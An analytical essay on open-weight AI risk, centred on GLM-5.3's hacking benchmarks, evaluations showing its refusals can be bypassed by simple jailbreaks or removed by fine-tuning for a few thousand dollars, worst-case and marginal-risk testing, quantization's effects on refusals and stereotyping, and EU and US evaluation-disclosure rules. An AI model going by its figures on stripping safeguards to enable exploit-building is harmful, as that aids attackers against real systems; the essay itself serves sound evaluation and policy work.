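Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai needed the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai had deliberately developed this skill by training the model on security tasks. Until the weights were released, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

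According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is close to the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3 with an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, which is why Anthropic had restricted it to trusted defenders five months earlier. They conclude that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, and that its release significantly increases what malicious hackers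 can do, though defenders can use it too.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the results don't show that either model is better. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, which suggests ten attempts at each. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could then mean anything from five tasks solved every time to all 41 solved about once, a difference that would matter to an attacker who needs one particular exploit.

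The other benchmark has 100 tasks based on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. GLM-5.3's successes show that it can do this work, but they are weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 is less able. If each model tried each task once, and two equally skilled models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about 12% of the time.

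CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on September 17, sounds more reserved. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best US models. In CAISI's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US score was 100%. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt, so GLM-5.3 scored 61% in CAISI's evaluation but 12% in Anthropic's. The two evaluators' conclusions are compatible because Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and a model four months behind should roughly match it.

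In a separate part of Anthropic's analysis, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests when asked directly. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk reports three techniques, with success rates of 64%, 92% and 100%, and says that two of them cannot be attempted through Claude's API. For those two, the comparison measures the protection from withholding the weights, not how well Anthropic trained Claude to refuse.

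Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400 at $2 per GPU hour. The more widely circulated figure of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate of what an experienced team would need (about 600 GPU hours at the same rate). Both figures are far below the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's threat model.

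Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI's findings support the claims about capability. The claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable. Z.ai trained it to refuse and spent two weeks on further safety work, but if someone can undo that for a few thousand dollars, the refusals offer little protection against anyone who can spend that much.

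### Judging weights by what someone could extract

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2026 by the Chinese organization Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, sets out a general rule for such cases. Under this rule, a closed model can be assessed as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight model should be assessed on the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. The framework defines such an actor as having expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer's own team, a somewhat stronger adversary than OpenAI assumed.

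According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. CAISI, AISI and SaferAI had all tested GLM-5.2 as released. Two months later, Z.ai had turned the same base into a model that was considerably better at hacking. An outsider with Z.ai's resources might have done something similar with the GLM-5.2 weights, but the result might well have been worse without Z.ai's data or its internal copy of the base model.

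OpenAI's hacking results suggest the opposite, that further training adds almost nothing. This may be because OpenAI's training set had only 264 challenges and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Z.ai was developing a commercial model and presumably did much more training. A worst-case result for a budget of a few million dollars therefore can't rule out larger gains by a company or government starting from the same weights.

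The framework also sorts adversaries into four levels: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors. Once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from a model and published the result, an ordinary user can download that copy without knowing how the team made it. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release. Most people lack the skill to remove refusals themselves, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume that this limits them to the original model.

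Elsewhere, though, the framework says that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because others cannot run them. The two statements are consistent if skill and hardware are treated as separate barriers. Someone who downloads a published copy of an altered model doesn't need the skill to make it, but still needs hardware to run it. A home computer is enough for a small model such as gpt-oss-20b, but a GLM-5.3 user would have to rent servers or find a host willing to offer the altered version.

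The framework therefore recommends that developers publish weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and uncensored or maliciously tuned versions. For riskier models, it recommends staged or restricted access and cites the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example. A delay gives defenders time to prepare and evaluators time to attack the model, but it doesn't limit who can get the weights once they are public. Publishing GLM-5.3 in full therefore had to be justified on the assumption that some copies would refuse almost nothing.

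### What such tests cost and what they miss

The objection that few evaluators can afford such tests applies much more to training a model for skill than to removing its refusals. In biology, most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and web browsing, so a much cheaper test might have found most of the danger. An evaluator with a few thousand dollars could at least test a copy that does not refuse, and keep it secure, as OpenAI did by not releasing its tuned weights.

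The framework would also reserve the most intensive and expensive evaluation for releases that exceed the best closed models. It recommends standard protocols for models that match them and lighter checks for models well below them, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama would not need a million-dollar attack.

A more serious problem is that worst-case tests depend on the tester's skill. OpenAI used its best reinforcement-learning methods, which few other organizations could match. A weaker team might have trained the model badly, seen no improvement and reported that it was safe. Even OpenAI may have fallen short. Wallace and colleagues list as limitations that they used small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try to teach the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

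OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related training data as gpt-oss, but did no better on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. This is indirect evidence that an attacker may gain little by adding back the documents filtered from gpt-oss's training data. But the comparison is between two different models, and nobody retrained gpt-oss on the missing documents to check.

Simulated attacks raise the lower bound on what an attacker could extract, although the framework describes them as tightening the upper bound. If one team has made a model do something harmful, another team can too, and a more skilful one may get further. CAISI acknowledged the same limit for its safeguards results on GLM-5.2. If several competent attempts have all stalled at about the same level, as OpenAI's did in cybersecurity, an evaluator can argue that the maximum is close to that level. That argument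 gets weaker with time, because training methods improve and the weights stay available.

A worst-case result should therefore come with the adversary's budget, amount of data, tools and number of attempts. A second laboratory could test the claim that "an attacker with $4,400 can remove nearly all of the refusals", but it could test "the worst case is below High" only if it knew which adversary the claim assumed.

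### Marginal risk

A model can look dangerous in a worst-case test and still make little difference to the world, because an attacker could have used something else. Let V be the highest harmful capability that an attacker with a given budget can get from the new model, and V₀ the highest from everything already available to that attacker. The marginal risk then depends on

M = max(0, V − V₀)

If existing models are just as useful, M is zero, however high V may be.

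Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. They found that other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and judged the added risk small. Their method probably overstated that risk, because they tuned gpt-oss but lacked the capacity to tune the other models. Suppose, with invented scores, that a new model scores 50 on a test after tuning, while the best existing model scores 45 as released and 49 after the same tuning. The comparison would show a margin of 5 points, but an attacker who can tune either model would gain only 1 point from the new one.

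A model's marginal risk depends on which other models count as available. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, but that doesn't make its marginal risk small, since Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to trusted users. A public closed model belongs in V₀ only at the level an attacker can reach despite its safeguards. OpenAI's biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, meant as an upper limit on that level because a real attacker would have to get past the ordinary o3's refusals.

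The fairest baseline for GLM-5.3's hacking ability is the best earlier open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government evaluators gave Kimi K3 the 41 tasks of ExploitBench in July 2026. The worst result for a defender is that the attacker can run any code they like, and Kimi K3 never got that far. The leading closed models, tested without their safeguards, got that far on 20 tasks on average. The article suggests that alarm about open-weight models may therefore be exaggerated. For GLM-5.3, released weeks later, the same result supports the alarm. If the strongest open-weight models could build no complete exploits in July, then GLM-5.3's 50 in 410 attempts are a substantial advance. The size of that advance is uncertain because the evaluators may have set up the two tests differently.

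There is still little evidence of actual harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an argument by Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, that the case for banning open-weight models is weaker because no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, over a month after its weights were released. The absence of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims may not discover an attack for months, and investigators can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, particularly if the attacker ran the model privately.

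Judging each release only by its margin also allows risk to build up. If ten models in a row each score 3 points higher than the last on a hacking test, every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but attackers end up with a model 30 points better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are out, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a series and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Under the framework, developers would periodically review whether the accumulated gains should change the threshold for release. Evaluators therefore need to report V alongside M and keep at least one older model in the comparison as a fixed point.

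### When a compressed copy is the worst case

When an attacker has limited hardware, the most dangerous configuration may be a compressed one. Compression usually reduces a model's capability somewhat, so the highest precision is otherwise a natural choice for a worst-case capability test.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, and GLM-5.3 has the same base. A common type of server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all:

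| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights alone | Eight-GPU servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 3 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 2 |
| 4.5 | 419 GB | 1 |
| 2.5 | 233 GB | 1, with more than half of its memory free |

An attacker with one such server can't load the 8-bit version. The 4.5-bit weights fit and leave about 220 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. For this attacker, the 8-bit and 16-bit versions are outside A(B), so their higher scores are irrelevant.

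Someone who rents hardware faces a trade-off instead. At $2 per GPU hour, one server costs $16 an hour and two cost $32. Suppose that the budget pays for 50 attempts at some exploit with the 8-bit version, or 100 with the 4-bit version. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the success rate per attempt were a hypothetical 1% with the 8-bit version and 0.8% with the 4-bit version, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 39.5% with the 8-bit version and 55.2% with the 4-bit version. When success is rare, the 4-bit version gives the attacker a better overall chance as long as its success rate per attempt is more than about half that of the 8-bit version.

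Small losses accumulate over long tasks. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds 98% of the time, the whole attack works in 52% of attempts. If compression lowers the rate per step to 97%, the attack works in only 38% of attempts, but two attempts still give a 61% chance of at least one success.

This arithmetic overstates the compressed copy's advantage for two reasons. First, two servers can usually handle more requests at once than one, so the 8-bit version may cost less than twice as much per attempt, particularly for an attacker who keeps all the hardware busy. Second, additional attempts bring diminishing returns, because a model that has failed at a task often fails again for the same reason. In the timed test that Baptista and Chen describe, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, an increase of 24% for three times as long. An attacker who wants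 one particular exploit may therefore do better with a more capable version than with more attempts.

The capability studies in the section on Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that good 4-bit builds would often keep enough skill for the trade to be worthwhile. However, tool-call errors like those Jang and colleagues saw could ruin an attack that allows few mistakes. None of these studies had models build exploits, and the models they tested were much smaller than GLM-5.3.

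Besides budget, another reason to include compressed copies in a worst-case test is that a 4-bit build may recover knowledge the developer tried to remove by unlearning. Lost refusals matter less in such a test, because an attacker who can spend $1,200 on removing refusals, or download a copy from someone who has, gains nothing from a build that refuses 10 percentage points less often.

An attacker short of money could also choose a smaller model. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller sibling of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits. Vonk reports that this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This shows that an attacker doesn't always need the largest model at full precision, though one success doesn't establish a success rate. Evaluators could compare the 8-bit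 model, a 4-bit copy and the smaller model by giving each the same budget, say $1,000, and counting the exploits each produces.

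## QuantiBias and what the law asks evaluators to record

Worst-case tests concern attackers, but a compressed model could also harm people who ask it ordinary questions. In July 2026, Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, published *QuantiBias*, which tests whether compressed models produce stereotypes that users didn't ask for. Ferrara also argued that every evaluation should name the precision and configuration it used. Current laws on advanced AI require developers to document their evaluations, but the details they require are mostly different.

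### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Most of the results come from Qwen3.6-27B, in its 16-bit version and in compressed builds down to 1.13 bits per weight. Ferrara repeated part of the work on Gemma-4-31B and ran a smaller screen of five other models.

The main open-ended test has 320 requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Some invite a stereotype, such as a request for jokes based on a cliché about Chinese people. Others don't, such as a question about whether to keep to a strict schedule at business workshops in Lisbon and Havana. A judge model decides whether each answer endorses a stereotype. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched off for the open-ended test:

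| Test | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Avoids the biased answer in multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Endorses a stereotype, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Endorses a stereotype, according to Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

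An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would have passed every build. On Gemma, refusal and multiple-choice scores also stayed high, but Claude found stereotypes in 27.6% of answers at 4.90 bits and 31.7% at 2.22 bits. A model can therefore do well on the usual short tests and still produce stereotypes when it writes freely. Kharinaev and colleagues saw multiple-choice testing fail in a similar way when a model without refusals kept its full score on safety knowledge.

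### The missing full-precision rate

Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit version, so there is no full-precision rate to compare with the 24% to 27%. The main test therefore cannot rule out that the original model produces stereotypes just as often. In the abstract, Ferrara nevertheless calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization.

The five-model screen suggests that much of the problem exists before heavy compression. Claude put every model's rate between 20% and 30%, and no model changed significantly between its 8-bit and 2-bit builds. With only 60 answers per build, however, the screen could have missed a moderate change. Since 8-bit weights usually behave much like the originals, the full-precision rates are probably similar. Giskard's *StereoTales*, which analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 leading models in ten languages, found harmful associations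 in every model's output.

How the rate changes with compression depends on the judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, it nearly doubled between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds, but with Claude it rose by about three points and then levelled off. Ferrara therefore describes the rise as provisional.

There are good reasons to distrust the Qwen judge. It correctly classified about 94% of the benchmark's reference answers, but on a sample of 160 real answers its verdicts were uncorrelated with those of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with each other on 85%. If Claude was right and the Qwen judge flagged no answers wrongly, it detected about 18% of the stereotypes at 4 bits and 29% at 1 bit. Part of the apparent rise in stereotyping could then come from blunter wording that is easier to detect. Abbas and colleagues warned of the same problem with refusal detectors.

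Ferrara also lists 48 prompts for which all six answers from the 4-bit build were neutral and at least one from the 1-bit build endorsed a stereotype, by the Qwen judge's count. These examples are less telling than they look. Suppose that every answer from either build had a 5% chance of containing a stereotype. The expected number of such prompts would be

320 × 0.95^6 × (1 − 0.95^6) ≈ 62

The number would be lower if some prompts were much riskier than others, but random sampling alone would still produce many such pairs. An outside judge then gave 10 of the 48 a severity score of zero. Some of the others are debatable too. In one, the model wrote a speech praising the dedication of colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador, as the user had asked.

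A second open-ended benchmark provides better evidence that heavy compression increases bias. On about 960 answers per build, Claude's rate rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, a difference too large to be chance. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more stereotyping after aggressive quantization, but less toxic language. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of answers could switch between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score. Very low precision therefore probably makes some models more biased. It is still unclear how much bias the 4-bit builds that most people run add to the original models.

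Letting a model reason before it answers may reduce stereotyped answers, but not reliably. By the Qwen judge's count, reasoning roughly halved the rate of stereotyped answers on Qwen3.6-27B but made no difference to Gemma at 4 bits, which gave 18 out of 480 with and without it. These figures are also provisional because they depend on the weaker judge.

Ferrara explains the pattern with margins, as other researchers did for refusal. To keep the chance of a changed decision below a chosen limit, a build needs at least

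b = ½ · log₂(κ · z² / m²)

bits per weight. Here m is the margin, κ measures how sensitive the decision is to changes in the weights, and z depends on the chosen limit. Halving the margin adds one bit to the requirement. A build could thus have enough precision to refuse a request for a bomb recipe but too little to keep stereotypes out of advice about a tenant. Methods that choose their rounding from sample text may not help, because that text is usually code and general chat.

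This explanation is plausible, but the rise with compression that it accounts for barely appears in Claude's verdicts on the main test. The explanation also treats rounding errors as random noise, whereas Kaya found that a build's particular errors can push its answers in one direction.

### Korean and Arabic prompts

Al Hakim and colleagues did test the full-precision originals. They put harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another model classify the answers:

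| Model | Language | Safe answers at full precision | Change with FP8, points | Change with 4-bit AWQ, points | Change with 4-bit GPTQ, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | −2.4 | −5.6 | −7.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | +0.5 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | −1.0 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | −0.6 | −5.6 | −8.4 |
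| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | −1.5 | −7.2 | −16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | −0.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | −2.2 | −3.8 | −9.1 |

An English-only test would have found no harm from 4-bit compression in Gemma or Qwen. In Korean and Arabic, every 4-bit build gave fewer safe answers than its original.

However, the language of the prompt can matter far more than precision. Before any compression, Llama's rate of safe answers was 68 points lower in Korean than in English. Some of the lost safe answers may have been replaced by nonsense rather than harmful help, because the classifier counted irrelevant or meaningless replies separately. This is a particular concern for the GPTQ build of Llama, whose score on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

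Al Hakim and colleagues also built AWQ copies that keep the 60% of weights most important to fairness and safety at 16 bits. For Llama, safe answers rose to 66.1% in Korean and 89.1% in Arabic, well above the uncompressed original. Keeping original weights doesn't explain why a copy should be so much safer than the original model. These copies also need more memory than an ordinary 8-bit build, since 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 average 11.2 bits per weight.

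### The proposal to name the tested build

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, August 2026) draws three conclusions for policy. An evaluation is valid only for the artifact that the evaluator ran, so it should record the precision and configuration. Required tests should include open-ended writing in more than one language. Anyone who compresses a model should test it again, because nothing in the usual methods protects fairness.

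*QuantiBias* supports the second recommendation better than the other two. If the 16-bit model also produces stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers, the standard tests missed the problem because their questions were wrong for detecting it, not because they were run on the wrong build. The audits of refusal in compressed builds are better evidence for testing the build that people use.

Ferrara's article wrongly states that precision labels understate a build's compression by a factor of three to 14. In the study's own measurements, the mixed-precision builds are compressed less than their labels indicate, using roughly 11% to 40% more bits per weight. The "4-bit" Qwen build has 5.24 bits per weight and the "2-bit" build has 2.79. The factor of three to 14 is the total reduction from 16 bits, since 16/5.24 is 3.1 and 16/1.13 is 14.2.

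The correction doesn't weaken the case for disclosure, because a label that is off by 40% still describes a build poorly. *QuantiBias* adds that even identical files can run differently, because the serving software determines whether the multiplications use 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. A useful record would therefore include the measured bits per weight, the precision of the arithmetic, the file hash and the other settings.

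### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing.

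The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives much more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. None of the ten commitments in its chapter on safety and security mentions quantization or numerical precision by name, but several provisions bear on the choice of configuration:

- **Evaluation:** Signatories assess a model's capabilities and tendencies. A recital adds that they should consider, where foreseeable, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.
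- **Elicitation:** Evaluators should match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the relevant appendix. Fine-tuning is among the suggested methods.
- **Expected modification:** Safeguards have to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, given how the developer releases the model.
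- **Disclosure:** A report to the EU's AI Office describes the model versions on the market, how their risks differ, how evaluators elicited the model, and how scores compare across versions and evaluation settings.

Under the elicitation rule, evaluators should in effect test both the configuration an adversary would use and the one an ordinary user would. If most people run a model at 4 bits, a developer that tested only its own 16-bit version would have trouble showing that its tests matched the model's expected use. A developer that publishes both 16-bit and FP8 weights should, on a natural reading, describe both in its report. The rule is less clear about 4-bit copies that other people publish.

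The public may see little of this. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it needs only high-level descriptions. They keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations in case the AI Office requests them. Under the code, a developer could record every configuration precisely without disclosing it to the people who download the model.

### Laws in three US states

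California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the duties common to such laws, and identifies independent verification as Illinois's main addition.

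The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" model, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

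These provisions do not require evaluators to record the precision or build they tested, and they set no standard for elicitation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonized, so California's and New York's laws probably have the same gaps.

It is also unclear whether a compressed build counts as a "substantially modified" model. Under the Illinois text, large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide this, so one developer could treat its 4-bit release as a new version that needs a new report, while another could treat its 4-bit release as the same model in a smaller file.

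The frameworks can make disclosure binding without a change in the law. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and from 2028 an independent auditor will check each year whether it has. If the developer commits in its framework to naming the exact build behind every published result, the auditor can check whether it did. But the law does not require the auditor to run any build of the model.

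The harms in *QuantiBias* are stereotypes in everyday advice, which fall outside this law in any case because they are not catastrophic risks. The Illinois text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### When someone else compresses the model

A hobbyist who compresses a large open-weight model to 2.5 bits and uploads the result should not count as a "frontier developer" under the Illinois text. The term covers someone who trains such a model or starts its training, and the hobbyist only rounds finished weights. Quantization-aware training would come closer to qualifying, because the text counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 operations.

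Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its new provider only if the modification is large. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary quantization uses a tiny fraction of that, so the hobbyist would have none of a provider's duties.

The original developer is still responsible for assessing foreseeable risks. In the Illinois text, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm to which deployment materially contributes. A developer therefore can't ignore compressed copies if those copies could foreseeably add to such a risk. Signatories of the EU code also agree to monitor their models after release, and the code suggests monitoring software repositories as one way to do this. Neither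 text clearly requires the developer to test the hobbyist's file, so it may go untested.

Most models that people run at home are too small for the strictest rules anyway. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

operations. That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the Illinois threshold. The EU Act also exempts small models released under free and open-source licences from much of the documentation it requires for other general-purpose models.

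### Official guidance

No US federal guidance on the subject is binding. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, and described the practices as voluntary. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, for comment. ANSI (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests of AI systems.

*Best Practice* (2026), the NAAIMES document mentioned in the first section, comes closer to the question of which configuration to test. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US. The document recommends that evaluators always score different models in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings to find out the most a model can do. It also says that test conditions should reflect real use as far as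 is practical, which favours testing a 4-bit build of a model that people mostly run at 4 bits.

However, the document mainly covers capability tests. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests, where the choice of build often matters most. The voluntary framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, by contrast, includes quantization among the changes developers should consider.

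| Text | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Applied from August 2, 2025; enforcement due from August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
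| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Comments closed March 31, 2026 |
| International Network's best practice | Guidance | July 2026 |

### What disclosure would achieve

Naming the build takes almost no effort, because evaluators already know which files they loaded. CAISI did it for GLM-5.2 in a few words, which was enough to warn readers that its refusal results might not hold for a 4-bit copy. Regulators could reasonably require evaluators to at least name the build now.

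But a developer could comply fully by writing "16-bit weights" next to every score and never testing anything else. Users of 4-bit copies would know that nobody had tested their build, but not whether it was safe. Disclosure could even make this worse if readers assumed a test was adequate because it was described in detail.

Requiring tests of particular builds would cost more. *QuantiBias* estimates that detecting a change in stereotyping within one family of models takes several hundred to more than a thousand prompts per build. Testing five builds with 1,000 prompts in each of eight languages would require 40,000 answers, and people would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. That is affordable for a company that trains frontier models, but not for most people who upload compressed copies.

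A rule could start with the builds a developer publishes or recommends, since the developer controls those files and profits from their use. For GLM-5.2, this would cover the 16-bit and FP8 versions. It would not cover 4-bit copies made by other people, however popular, unless a regulator or an independent evaluator paid to test them.
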